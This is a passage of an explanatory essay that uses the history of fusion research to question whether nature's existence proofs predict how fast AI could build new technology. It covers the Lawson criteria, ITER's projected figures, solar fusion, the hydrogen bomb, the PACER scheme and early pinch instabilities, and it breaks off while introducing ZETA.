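# Stellar fusion as an existence proof that has not yet produced fusion power

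## What an existence proof claims, and how fusion progress is measured

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. It heats the Sun and the other stars. Physicists have worked since the 1940s towards a reactor that would fuse nuclei on Earth and turn the heat into electricity. Their machines have fused nuclei many times, but no power plant runs on fusion yet.

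Stars are an existence proof of fusion because they show that the laws of physics allow it. The term comes from mathematics, where an existence proof may show that an object exists without giving a method of constructing it. Outside mathematics, people often go further and argue that if nature does something, it is possible, and so a sufficiently capable inventor could soon build a machine that does it. The record of fusion research is long enough to test that inference.

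The inference combines three claims: that physics allows the process, that a machine of human scale can perform it, and that such a machine can run reliably at a price someone will pay. Evidence for one may not establish the others. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa said that hydrogen bombs had shown beyond doubt that fusion was possible, but that great effort and large sums had still not made it a useful source of energy. The nuclear engineer Lawrence Lidsky (1983) doubted the third claim. He thought the kind of fusion reactor then under development would "almost certainly be too expensive and unreliable for commercial use", and compared it with the zeppelin and the supersonic airliner, which worked but found too few buyers. STOA, the European Parliament's technology-assessment office, used a similar division in its appraisal of fusion research, which has separate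 chapters on scientific feasibility, engineering feasibility and economics. In this field, "scientific feasibility" usually means that a laboratory plasma can return as much energy as its heating consumed, so the term covers the performance of a machine as well as the laws of physics.

The distinction matters for forecasts about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Some forecasters expect such systems to produce, within a year or two, technologies as advanced as spacecraft that approach the speed of light. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies AI trends, points out that such forecasts require estimates of both how capable the AIs will be and how hard the particular technology is to build. Almost nobody works on the second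 estimate, and forecasters tend to rely on existence proofs instead. For example, fruit-fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about what AIs could build. The history of fusion research shows how hard one technology has been to develop despite an existence proof, although only for human inventors.

### Why fusion releases energy, and why the fuel must be hot

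The strong nuclear force binds protons and neutrons into nuclei. When two light nuclei merge, their particles usually bind more tightly, and the products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei. The lost mass becomes energy of motion, according to Einstein's E = mc².

Most fusion research aims at the deuterium-tritium (D-T) reaction, between two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus has one proton and one neutron, and a tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. They fuse to form a helium nucleus and a free neutron, which have about 0.4 per cent less mass in total than the original nuclei. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times what a chemical reaction yields per molecule. The helium nucleus carries 3.5 MeV and the neutron 14.1 MeV. The two particles fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, so the neutron, with a quarter of the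 mass, gets four times the energy.

In every D-T machine, the electrically charged helium nucleus collides with the surrounding fuel and can keep it hot. The neutron has no charge, so it escapes the fuel and carries four fifths of the energy into the wall. Only the remaining fifth is available to sustain the reaction.

Nuclei do not fuse readily because they all carry positive charge and repel one another. The strong force acts only at very short range, so nuclei must approach at high speed to get close enough for it to bind them, as Dooley (2013) explains in *Lawson's magic formula*. An accelerator can supply that speed by firing a beam of nuclei at a target, but Wurzel and Hsu (2021) point out in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that fast nuclei slow down in the fuel much sooner than they fuse. Researchers therefore usually heat the whole fuel until its nuclei move fast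 enough at random. Dooley puts the useful range at 100 to 200 million degrees. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Physicists state plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million kelvin, so Dooley's range is roughly 9 to 17 keV.

### Two ways to hold the plasma

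Magnetic confinement works because the charged particles in a plasma spiral around the lines of a strong magnetic field and cross them only slowly. Engineers shape the field to keep the plasma off the walls of a vacuum chamber, slow the leakage of heat and trap the helium nuclei long enough for them to give up their energy. The plasma has hundreds of thousands of times fewer particles per cubic metre than ordinary air, and the field has to hold it for seconds or longer.

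Inertial confinement works with dense fuel and very short times. In the usual scheme, which John Nuckolls and colleagues described in 1972, lasers boil off the surface of a small hollow capsule, either directly or by heating a surrounding metal can that gives off X-rays. The surface material flies outward and drives the rest of the shell inward. The collapsing shell compresses and heats a small region at the centre, the hot spot, where fusion begins. If the hot spot gets hot and dense enough, the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it. Only its own inertia holds the fuel together, and it blows apart in a fraction of a billionth of a second.

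### Lawson's calculation

In a secret report of 1955, John Lawson, an engineer in the British fusion programme, worked out how hot and dense a fusion plasma must be, and for how long. According to an obituary on the website of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), he wanted to pin the matter down because he found Peter Thonemann, who led the group, "so enthusiastic and so unrealistic" about fusion. Lawson presented the result publicly in September 1957, while the experiments were still secret.

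The calculation is a household budget for energy, and Wurzel and Hsu's version of it needs only a few lines. Take a cubic metre of plasma that contains *n* fuel nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, together with *n* electrons, all at the same temperature *T*. The number of fusion reactions per second is *n*²⟨σv⟩/4. The quantity ⟨σv⟩, the reactivity, expresses how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature, and the factor of a quarter arises because there are *n*/2 nuclei of each kind. Each reaction gives a helium nucleus the energy *E*α = 3.5 MeV. If the helium nuclei stay in the plasma, they heat it at the rate

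heating = *n*²⟨σv⟩*E*α / 4

But the plasma loses energy in two ways. Electrons emit X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, whenever a nucleus deflects them. This radiation removes energy at the rate *Cn*²√*T*, where *C* is a known constant. Heat also leaks out of the plasma. Each particle has an average thermal energy of 3*T*/2, and there are 2*n* particles, so the cubic metre stores 3*nT*. The energy confinement time τE is the stored energy divided by the rate at which the plasma loses it. Wurzel and Hsu count the radiation separately, so heat leaks out at the rate 3*nT*/τE.

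Lawson first considered only the energy lost to radiation. Fusion heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so their ratio depends only on temperature. Wurzel and Hsu find that heating by the helium nuclei that fusion produces exceeds radiation losses above 4.3 keV, about 50 million kelvin. Below that temperature, a D-T plasma that lets its X-rays escape cannot keep itself hot, however good its confinement.

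With the leak included, the plasma sustains itself when

*n*²⟨σv⟩*E*α / 4 = *Cn*²√*T* + 3*nT*/τE

Dividing by *n*² and rearranging gives

*n*τE = 3*T* / (⟨σv⟩*E*α/4 − *C*√*T*)

Everything on the right depends only on temperature, so for each temperature there is one value of density times confinement time, *n*τE, at which the plasma needs no outside heat. That state is called ignition, although laser laboratories also use the word for a more modest result. The lowest value of *n*τE that allows ignition is 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre, at 26 keV. Because a plasma has to meet requirements for both temperature and *n*τE, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) prefer the plural "Lawson criteria" in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, an update of their earlier survey.

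A reactor can be useful without igniting, because operators can keep heating the plasma from outside. Scientific gain, written *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating or laser energy delivered to the plasma or target. Helium nuclei supply heat equal to a fifth of the fusion power, and outside heating adds 1/*Q* of the fusion power. The two sources are equal at a gain of 5. At a gain of 10 the helium nuclei supply two thirds of the heat, and ignition corresponds to an infinite gain. The minimum *n*τE for a gain of 1 is 2.5 × 10¹⁹, about a sixth of the value for ignition.

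Lawson's own version was simpler. He left out the leak of heat, and in the pulsed case he also assumed that the helium nuclei escaped. His standard for a "useful" reactor was a gain of 2. He assumed that a plant could convert a third of its heat into useful energy. A pulse that took in one unit of energy and released two more by fusion would then yield three units of heat, just enough to supply the one unit needed for the next pulse.

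### The triple product

Researchers often multiply the criterion by temperature and quote the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. A plasma's pressure is proportional to density times temperature, and the University of Texas' *Lawson Criterion* explains that stability limits this pressure in a magnetic machine, so a hotter plasma must be less dense. Designers therefore want the temperature that gives the most fusion for a given pressure. The triple product needed for ignition is lowest at 14 keV, where it is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre. A gain of 1 needs at least 4.6 × 10²⁰.

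The limit on pressure explains the thin plasma better than the reason Dooley gives, which is that bremsstrahlung becomes overwhelming at high density. Wurzel and Hsu's derivation shows that fusion heating and bremsstrahlung increase with density at the same rate, so raising the density does not make the radiation overtake the heating.

The triple product also shows why nearly everyone starts with D-T fuel. Deuterium is far easier to obtain than tritium, but Wurzel and Hsu calculate that igniting deuterium alone, at 52 keV, requires nearly forty times the triple product that D-T does, even if the plasma also burns the tritium and helium-3 it produces. Some companies favour a mixture of ordinary hydrogen and boron because its main reaction releases no neutrons, but in Wurzel and Hsu's model its gain does not reach 1 at any temperature.

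### A worked example: the values projected for ITER

ITER is a very large magnetic machine under construction in France. In their 2025 update Wurzel and Hsu list its projected density as 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, its temperature as 20 keV and its energy confinement time as 3.7 seconds. The product of density and time is

10²⁰ × 3.7 = 3.7 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre

and the triple product is

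10²⁰ × 20 × 3.7 = 7.4 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre

With the same values, each cubic metre of plasma stores 3*nT*, or about 1 megajoule, and leaks energy at 1 megajoule per 3.7 seconds, or about 0.26 megawatts. Bremsstrahlung removes another 0.02 megawatts. At 20 keV the reactivity is about 4.3 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so the helium nuclei deliver about 0.6 megawatts. That is twice the losses, so on these numbers ITER would ignite.

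ITER's stated goal, however, is a gain of 10. The projected density and temperature are for the centre of the plasma, and both fall towards the edge. For tokamaks, ring-shaped machines such as ITER, Wurzel and Hsu take the central temperature to be twice the average and the central density one and a half times the average. At 10 keV the reactivity is only about a quarter of its value at 20 keV, so the outer plasma contributes much less fusion than the centre. Impurities such as wall atoms and spent helium reduce performance further by increasing radiation and displacing fuel. A triple product computed from central values can therefore exceed the ignition threshold in a machine that will not ignite.

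The energy confinement time measures how fast energy leaks from the plasma, not how long the plasma lasts. ITER's is 3.7 seconds, but its plasma is meant to last far longer. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes use the pulse duration in place of the energy confinement time, which inflates the result.

### Density can replace time, but neither can replace heat

Doubling a plasma's density doubles how often each nucleus collides with others, so the plasma needs to hold its energy for only half as long to give each nucleus the same chance of fusing. Density and confinement time therefore enter Lawson's formula only as a product, and a designer may choose any combination that gives the required value.

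Fusion machines can reach similar products of density and confinement time with very different values of each. In 1994, Nova, a laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, compressed a capsule for about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Wurzel and Hsu give the product of density and time as 2.8 × 10²⁰, not far below the figure projected for ITER. Nova's confinement time was about 70 billion times shorter than ITER's projected time, but its density was more than 50 billion times higher.

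Nova came nowhere near producing net energy, because its fuel reached only 0.9 keV. Fusion reactivity depends strongly on temperature, rising more than a thousandfold between 2 and 20 keV. Nuclei that are too slow to overcome their repulsion mostly bounce off one another. Confining them for longer or at higher density produces more of these collisions, while the plasma keeps losing energy through radiation.

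Alcator C, a tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the point for magnetic machines. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984) reported that it had passed the break-even threshold for density times confinement time. The magazine put that threshold at 6 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, a stricter figure than Wurzel and Hsu's. The headline was correct about this product, but the plasma was at 1.5 keV, well below the 4.3 keV at which helium heating can exceed radiation losses.

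The triple product can hide this failing, because a large density or a long confinement time can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that uses an electric current to crush a metal cylinder of magnetised fuel, has exceeded a triple product of 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, level with a magnetic machine at a gain of 1. But its fuel was at 2.6 keV, and Wurzel and Hsu say the comparison does not hold. The triple product is a fair guide for magnetic machines between roughly 10 and 30 keV. In the lower part of that range, reactivity rises with about the square of temperature, so the ratio of helium heating to heat loss is nearly proportional to the triple product.

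Laser fusion designers aim to heat the fuel to about 4 keV before the burn begins, because the speed of the implosion limits how hot compression alone can make it. The burn can start slightly below the 4.3 keV threshold because the dense shell around the hot spot stops most of the X-rays from escaping.

### From scientific gain to electricity

A scientific gain above 1 means that the fuel released more energy than the heating system or laser delivered to it. Scientific gain does not account for the electricity that the heating system or laser consumed, or for the heat that a power station wastes when it makes electricity. Wall-plug gain does account for the electricity consumed, because it is the fusion energy released divided by all the electricity the machine draws.

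Suppose a magnetic machine and a laser machine both reach a scientific gain of 2, and each draws 100 units of electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give typical efficiencies of 70 per cent for turning electricity into plasma heating and 10 per cent for turning it into laser light. They assume that a steam turbine converts 40 per cent of the resulting heat, including both the heating energy and the fusion energy, into electricity.

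| Units of energy | Magnetic machine | Laser machine |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity drawn | 100 | 100 |
| Energy delivered to plasma or target | 70 | 10 |
| Fusion energy released | 140 | 20 |
| Total heat | 210 | 30 |
| Electricity from the turbine | 84 | 12 |
| Net electricity | −16 | −88 |
| Wall-plug gain | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The laser machine doubles the energy delivered to its target but loses 88 of every 100 units of electricity it draws. The magnetic machine has a wall-plug gain above 1 but still uses more electricity than it produces, because the turbine wastes more than half of the heat. With these efficiencies, the magnetic machine needs a scientific gain of about 2.6 to power itself, and the laser machine needs 24. A plant also needs electricity left to sell, so Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that scientific gain times heating efficiency should be at least 10. They therefore call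 for a gain of about 20 from magnetic machines and 100 from lasers.

The scientific gain a plant needs to produce net electricity depends heavily on its efficiencies. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a gain of only 0.5 would be enough if the plant could recover 95 per cent of all its output as electricity and return it to the plasma at 90 per cent efficiency. A steam turbine cannot reach that recovery rate, and D-T fuel releases most of its energy in neutrons, which can be used for little except making heat.

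None of these ratios includes the cost of the machine or the hours it spends under repair. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important dimensions of progress, alongside economics and social acceptance. They observe that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower demonstrated temperatures and confinement than the leading tokamaks and lasers because they expect such designs to be easier to make affordable and socially acceptable.

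## The Sun and the hydrogen bomb: two proofs that fusion releases energy

### How physicists traced sunlight to fusion

The Sun gives off 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts. Victorian physicists thought it produced this heat by slowly shrinking under its own gravity, but Lord Kelvin calculated that shrinking could have powered it for only about 20 million years. Geologists thought the Earth was at least 100 million years old, as Kragh recounts in *Before Bethe* (2022), a history of early theories of solar energy.

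Measurements of mass gave a better answer. The Cambridge scientist Francis Aston found that a helium atom has about 0.7 per cent less mass than four hydrogen atoms. In *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington (1920) proposed that stars build helium out of hydrogen and shine because the missing mass becomes energy. Even if a star started with only 5 per cent hydrogen, he argued, this process would supply more than enough heat. He also had evidence that the heat did not come from contraction. The star Delta Cephei brightens and dims every few days, and if it were contracting fast enough to supply its own heat, that period should shorten by 40 seconds a year. Astronomers had watched it since 1785 and found a change of at most about a tenth of a second a year. Eddington already saw a practical use for the stars' energy, "for the well-being of the human race—or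 for its suicide".

At that time the Sun proved only that some very large source of energy existed. Eddington wavered for years between fusion and the annihilation of protons with electrons, as Kragh shows in *Reluctant Pioneer of Nuclear Astrophysics* (2021). The physicist Niels Bohr wondered whether stars break the law of conservation of energy. Astronomers put the inside of the Sun at 40 million degrees, which by the physics of the day was far too cool for protons to overcome their repulsion and fuse. Eddington answered with an existence proof in his 1926 book, *The internal constitution of the stars*. He argued that helium exists, so something must have made it, and that anyone who thought the stars too cool should "go and find a hotter place".

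Kragh points out that nearly all the helium in the universe formed in the big bang, which was hotter than the Sun. Eddington was right about the Sun, but the existence of helium showed only that it could form somewhere in nature.

Quantum mechanics removed the objection about temperature. A particle has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. In 1928 George Gamow used this effect, called tunnelling, to explain how particles escape from radioactive nuclei. A year later Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans reversed the calculation to work out how often nuclei would tunnel into one another inside a star. They imagined a light nucleus that absorbs four protons and two electrons one after another and then ejects a helium nucleus. The details were wrong, since nobody discovered the neutron until 1932. Kragh found only six citations of their paper in its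 first three years.

Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge fused deuterium nuclei in 1934 by firing an accelerator beam at a target. They did this before anyone could explain how the Sun fused nuclei, but they did not connect their result with the stars.

In 1938 and 1939, physicists worked out how stars fuse hydrogen into helium. By February 1938, Hans Bethe and Charles Critchfield had a fairly accurate rate for the fusion of two protons, according to *Nuclear Astrophysics Before 1957* (2007). The remaining steps to helium are so fast that they hardly affect the energy output. Bethe then found a second route, in which a carbon nucleus absorbs four protons in turn, releases a helium nucleus and becomes carbon again. Bethe's *Energy production in stars* (1939) named this carbon cycle as the most important energy source in ordinary stars. The cycle needed a central temperature of 18.5 million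 degrees to account for the Sun's output. Astronomers' models gave 19 million, which looked like strong confirmation.

The temperature at the Sun's center is actually 15.7 million kelvin, lower than Bethe assumed. By his estimate, the carbon cycle's output rises with the sixteenth power of temperature, so the lower temperature reduces it by a factor of about fourteen, while the proton-proton chain loses less than half its output. The Sun therefore runs mainly on the proton-proton chain, and the carbon cycle dominates in heavier, hotter stars. Physicists took nineteen years from Eddington's proposal to find the right reactions, even though they could observe fusion's effects in the Sun throughout, and they then wrongly identified the carbon cycle as the Sun's main energy source.

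### A first step that almost never happens

The published version of Bethe's Nobel lecture, *Energy Production in Stars* (1968), gives the formula behind these calculations. The likelihood that two nuclei fuse when they meet with energy *E*, expressed as an effective target area σ, is

σ(*E*) = (*S*/*E*) × e^(−√(*E*G/*E*))

The exponential is the chance of tunnelling, and for two protons *E*G is about 490 keV. The factor *S* covers what happens once the nuclei touch. Protons that fuse in the Sun typically meet with an energy of about 6 keV, so the exponent is about −9 and the chance of tunnelling is roughly 1 in 8,000. Do the Math's *Nuclear Fusion*, an essay by a physicist who doubts that fusion power will be economical, estimates that protons would need a temperature of about 5 billion degrees to touch without tunnelling. At 15.7 million degrees, practically no protons are fast enough to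 do so, although the essay attributes the Sun's fusion largely to a few that are.

Making two protons touch is much easier than making them fuse. Two protons alone cannot form a stable nucleus, so they fly apart again unless one turns into a neutron during the instant of contact. Only the weak interaction, the force behind one kind of radioactive decay, can make that change, and it hardly ever acts in so short a time. When it does, the pair becomes a deuterium nucleus and emits a positron and a neutrino.

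The factor *S* expresses how rare this is. *Solar fusion III* (2024), a review of the measurements and theory, gives 4.09 × 10⁻²⁵ MeV barns for the first step. For the next step, in which the deuterium nucleus captures another proton and becomes helium-3, it gives 2.03 × 10⁻⁷ MeV barns, about 500 million billion times as much. Two helium-3 nuclei then merge into ordinary helium and release two protons. Do the Math roughly estimates that one in 10²⁶ collisions in the Sun's core leads to fusion.

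Bethe saw "no chance of observing such a slow reaction on earth". The rate is still too low for any laboratory to measure at solar energies, so *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026) calculates it from theory. The slowness also keeps the Sun stable. The Estonian astronomer Ernst Öpik noticed in 1938 that if an experiment could detect the reaction, the Sun would produce so much energy that it would blow up or swell to about nine times its present radius.

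Engineers therefore cannot use the Sun's fuel. Deuterium and tritium already contain the neutrons needed to form helium, so they fuse without the weak interaction. Fusion laboratories pursue this reaction, which contributes practically nothing to sunlight. The evidence that it works came from accelerators.

### A power station with the Sun's power density

The Sun is powerful because it is big. Each kilogram of it produces about 0.0002 watts on average. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) estimates that a human body gives off about 1 watt per kilogram, some 5,000 times as much. The Sun averages 0.27 watts per cubic metre. Fusion is fastest at the centre, but even there the output in solar models is only about 280 watts per cubic metre, less than three 100-watt light bulbs use.

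Suppose that engineers could reproduce the centre of the Sun and wanted 1 gigawatt of electricity from it, the output of a large power station. At a turbine efficiency of 40 per cent they would need 2.5 gigawatts of heat:

2.5 × 10⁹ watts ÷ 280 watts per cubic metre ≈ 9 million cubic metres

At the solar centre's output per cubic metre, the station would be a ball about 260 metres across. At the density there, 158 tonnes per cubic metre, it would weigh about 1.4 billion tonnes, and its container would have to withstand more than 200 billion times atmospheric pressure. At the Sun's average output per cubic metre, the station would fill about 9 cubic kilometres.

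The plasma in a useful reactor has to be much hotter and much less dense than the centre of the Sun. The table compares the Sun's centre with the central values that Wurzel and Hsu list for ITER.

| | Centre of the Sun | Centre of ITER's plasma (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 15.7 million K (1.35 keV) | 230 million K (20 keV) |
| Density (kg per cubic metre) | 158,000 | 0.0000004 |
| Energy confinement time | about 30 million years (whole Sun) | 3.7 seconds |
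| Fusion power per cubic metre | about 280 watts | about 3 million watts |

The Sun sustains a more difficult reaction than D-T fusion at only 1.35 keV, while a D-T plasma must reach 4.3 keV to make up for the X-rays it emits. The Sun can run cooler because X-rays cannot readily leave it. Eddington compared a star to a sieve in which radiation is absorbed and re-emitted over and over, so that it may take hundreds of years to reach the surface. A laboratory plasma is transparent, so its X-rays reach the wall at once.

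The Sun stores enough heat to cover its present losses for about 30 million years. This figure follows from Bethe's account of the old theory that shrinkage powered the Sun. Half of the gravitational energy released as the Sun formed became stored heat and the other half escaped as radiation, and each half would cover 30 million years of losses at the present rate. Because the Sun loses its heat so slowly, a weak source can keep it hot, whereas a reactor that loses its heat within seconds has to replace it just as quickly.

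Gravity provides this confinement, but only in very massive objects. The weight of the outer layers squeezes and heats the core. A ball of hydrogen needs about a twelfth of the Sun's mass, or nearly 28,000 times the Earth's, before its centre becomes hot enough for steady fusion of ordinary hydrogen. In a lighter ball, the electrons resist further squeezing before the centre gets that hot. Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen, has less than an eightieth of the required mass.

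So the Sun supports the first of the three claims, that the laws of physics allow fusion to release energy. It is almost no evidence for the second, that a human-scale machine can do it, because the Sun's fusion depends on a mass that no machine can have. The third claim concerns reliability and price. The Sun is very reliable, but it did not have to be built, so it doesn't show what a fusion plant would cost.

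### The bomb took eleven years

The hydrogen bomb provided evidence for the second claim. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to fellow physicist Edward Teller that a fission bomb might set off fusion, and a group under J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the idea at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. The fission bomb took priority during the war. According to Power Magazine, Teller pressed for a hydrogen bomb after the war and Oppenheimer opposed it. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. On 1 November 1952 the United States set off the first full-scale device on a Pacific atoll, with the force of about 10 million tonnes of TNT.

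The test came eleven years after the first conversation and less than three years after Truman's order. Fusion could thus provide a weapon long before it could provide electricity.

A fission explosion drives the hydrogen bomb, which accounts for much of the difference between the bomb and a reactor. American laboratories already had this extremely powerful source of heat by 1945, and weapon designers did not need to recover the energy they used. A reactor has to heat its fuel with electricity and produce more energy than it takes in. Under the Lawson criteria, dense fuel can also burn in a very short time, so a bomb's fuel can fuse while the bomb flies apart. The thin plasma in a magnetic machine needs far longer, but Do the Math calculates that, without confinement, plasma at 100 million degrees would spread to the size of a football field in a tenth of a millisecond.

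Engineers also could not simply build a smaller bomb and put it in a boiler. A fission explosion needs a minimum amount of material, and even a small one would wreck any ordinary vessel. Laser laboratories avoid this problem by using light to compress a tiny fuel capsule, but they had to develop the lasers first. Unlike a bomb, which only has to work once, a power station has to withstand its own reactions for decades.

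Military priority may explain why the hydrogen bomb came quickly, but it does not explain why a controlled fusion reactor was so much harder to build than a controlled fission one. Governments paid for the bomb more readily, and the speed of the work after 1950 suggests that money and urgency helped. With fission, however, the reactor came before the bomb. A team in Chicago ran the first controlled reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first fission bomb. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, a sceptical essay on fusion, notes that fission is relatively easy to control because the reaction can continue at a low level. A neutron has no charge, so it can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, and operators can slow the reaction by inserting a material that absorbs neutrons. Fusion can't be sustained at a low level in the same way, because a plasma that is only half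 hot enough produces little energy and cools down.

### PACER: electricity from hydrogen bombs

One group proposed to skip the problem of control. The United States already had a programme, Plowshare, for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. *The Plowshare Program*, a history from the Livermore weapons laboratory (LLNL), describes the programme's first test, Gnome, held in December 1961. The test was conducted partly to find out whether engineers could recover power from the heat of a 3.1-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt bed. The explosion left a cavity about 50 metres wide.

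In the 1970s the Los Alamos laboratory worked on a plan to do this with fusion. *PACER Program*, Shreffler and Roush's report for fiscal year 1974, describes a station that would set off fusion explosives in a large underground cavity full of steam and pipe the steam to a conventional power plant. Moir (1989) describes explosions of 20 kilotons in a cavity about 200 metres across, filled with steam at 500 °C and 200 times atmospheric pressure.

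According to *Peaceful nuclear explosives to make electrical energy*, a summary of later work on the idea, one explosion every three hours would yield 1,000 megawatts of electricity. These figures are hard to reconcile. Each 20-kiloton explosion would release about 84 trillion joules, so that schedule would supply 7.7 gigawatts of heat, and the station would waste 87 per cent of it. At 40 per cent efficiency, one explosion every nine hours would be enough. Even at that rate, a single station would use more than 900 nuclear explosives a year, compared with about 2,900 on the three-hour schedule.

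Unlike every other fusion scheme, PACER relied on an energy source that already worked. Physics did not rule the plan out, although nobody had shown that a cavity could survive thousands of explosions. The other difficulties were cost, security and public consent. At 40 per cent efficiency, each explosion would generate about 9 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would bring in about $450,000, which would have to pay for the explosive and a share of the cavity, the turbines and the guards. A country with a hundred such stations would have to manufacture and transport at least 90,000 nuclear explosives a year without losing one to theft.

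The project ended within a few years, and no one built a station. Moir's revised version lined the cavity with steel, replaced the steam with droplets of molten salt and reduced the explosions to about 2 kilotons. Smaller explosions would strain the cavity less, but the station would need one every 20 minutes, or about 26,000 a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit them all, since it makes no exception for peaceful explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force.

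## ZETA and the first fusion machines: how instabilities defeated them

### What the founders expected

While weapon designers worked on the hydrogen bomb, a few physicists were trying to hold hot plasma in a magnetic field. On 24 March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his country had achieved controlled fusion. He cancelled the programme a year later, and Fumento describes its results as fraudulent. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008) credits the announcement with stimulating real research in the United States and the Soviet Union.

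One American who responded was Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astronomer, who proposed the stellarator that year. In a straight tube, particles would escape along the magnetic field lines and out of the ends. A ring has no ends, but its field is stronger near the hole, which makes particles drift slowly up or down. Spitzer twisted the ring into a figure of eight so that the drifts in its two halves would cancel. External coils supplied the whole confining field.

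British physicists preferred a simpler device, the pinch, in which the plasma's own current makes the magnetic field. Peter Thonemann had studied currents in rings of gas at Oxford. According to PPPL, his work moved to the government laboratory at Harwell in 1952 and continued in secret. At Los Alamos, the British-born physicist James Tuck built a pinch that he called the Perhapsatron.

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. His existence proof was the hydrogen bomb, which had already released fusion energy, and he argued that no known science ruled out doing so under control. He based his timescale on fission, noting that Enrico Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists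 found him highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew the secret American results. He called the problem "unprecedented in difficulty" and declined to give a date, according to *Harnessing H-Power*, a newspaper report from the conference.

### How a pinch works, and why it breaks up

To make a pinch, operators drive a large electric current through a thin gas. The current turns the gas into plasma and heats it, as a current heats a wire. It also produces a magnetic field that circles the column and squeezes it. At the surface of a column of radius *a* that carries a current *I*, the field and its inward pressure are

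*B* = μ₀*I* / 2π*a*  and  *p* = *B*² / 2μ₀

where μ₀ is a constant of nature. A current of 200,000 amperes in a column 10 centimetres in radius gives a field of 0.4 tesla and a pressure of about 0.6 atmospheres. The column shrinks until the pressure of the plasma balances that of the field.

This balance is unstable. If the column narrows at one point to a radius of 5 centimetres, the whole current still has to pass through the neck, so the field there doubles and its pressure quadruples to 2.5 atmospheres. If the plasma were trapped in the neck, squeezing it into a quarter of its volume would raise its pressure about tenfold, enough to resist the field. But the plasma can escape lengthwise into the wider parts of the column, so the neck keeps narrowing until it cuts the column. Physicists call this the sausage instability, after the string of bulges it produces.

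A bend in the column also grows. The magnetic field lines circle the column like rings on a rod. Where the column bends, they crowd together on the inside of the curve and spread apart on the outside. The stronger field on the inside pushes the column further outward, which sharpens the bend. This kink instability can throw the plasma against the wall.

Both instabilities grow in roughly the time a pressure wave takes to cross the column. In deuterium at a million degrees, such waves travel at about 120 kilometres a second, so they cross 10 centimetres in about a microsecond. A ripple of a tenth of a millimetre would need about seven microseconds to grow as large as the column's radius. To reach a gain of 1 within one microsecond, the plasma would have to contain about as many nuclei per cubic metre as air does molecules. At 20 keV, its pressure would exceed a million atmospheres.

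### What theory could predict

By 1952, British and American teams had seen their pinches break up. Two years later Martin Kruskal and Martin Schwarzschild of Princeton published *Some Instabilities of a Completely Ionized Plasma*, which showed mathematically that a pinched column is unstable to bending. Their analysis relied on laws of electromagnetism and fluid motion known since the nineteenth century, so a good theorist could have found this instability before Alan Ware and a colleague built an early pinch at Imperial College London in 1947, although few people had a reason to look for it.

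*Plasma Instabilities*, an introductory tutorial by McClements, derives the sausage and kink instabilities by the normal-mode method. The theorist assumes a small disturbance that grows in proportion to e^(γ*t*), where *t* is time, puts it into the plasma equations and solves for the growth rate γ. The algebra is manageable for a straight cylinder but quickly becomes hard for more complicated shapes.

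Bernstein, Frieman and colleagues (1958), in *An Energy Principle for Hydromagnetic Stability Problems*, offered a more general test. Imagine that every part of the plasma moves by a small displacement ξ, and calculate the resulting change δ*W* in the energy stored in the plasma and the field. If δ*W* is negative, the displacement releases energy, and the plasma speeds up in that direction like a ball rolling off a hilltop. For a disturbance that keeps its shape as it grows, the rate follows from

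γ² = −δ*W* / (½∫ρξ² d*V*)

where ρ is the plasma's density and the integral covers its volume. A single displacement with negative δ*W* proves that a design is unstable. To prove it stable, the theorist must rule out every possible displacement.

Even then, the proof holds only for a plasma that conducts perfectly. In such a plasma, magnetic field lines move with the plasma and cannot break and rejoin. Real plasma has a little resistance, so its field lines can break and rejoin, which allows other instabilities to grow. Harold Furth, John Killeen and Marshall Rosenbluth published the standard theory of these resistive instabilities in 1963.

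### ZETA

By the mid-1950s theorists had a remedy for the sausage and the kink. Operators could first apply a weak magnetic field along the tube, which the pinch would then trap and compress. Where the column narrows to half its radius, the trapped field's pressure rises sixteenfold but the squeezing field's only fourfold, so the neck stops shrinking. The trapped field lines also resist bending, and a metal wall around the plasma magnetically repels the column when it comes close. American calculations suggested that a pinch with the right proportions would be stable.

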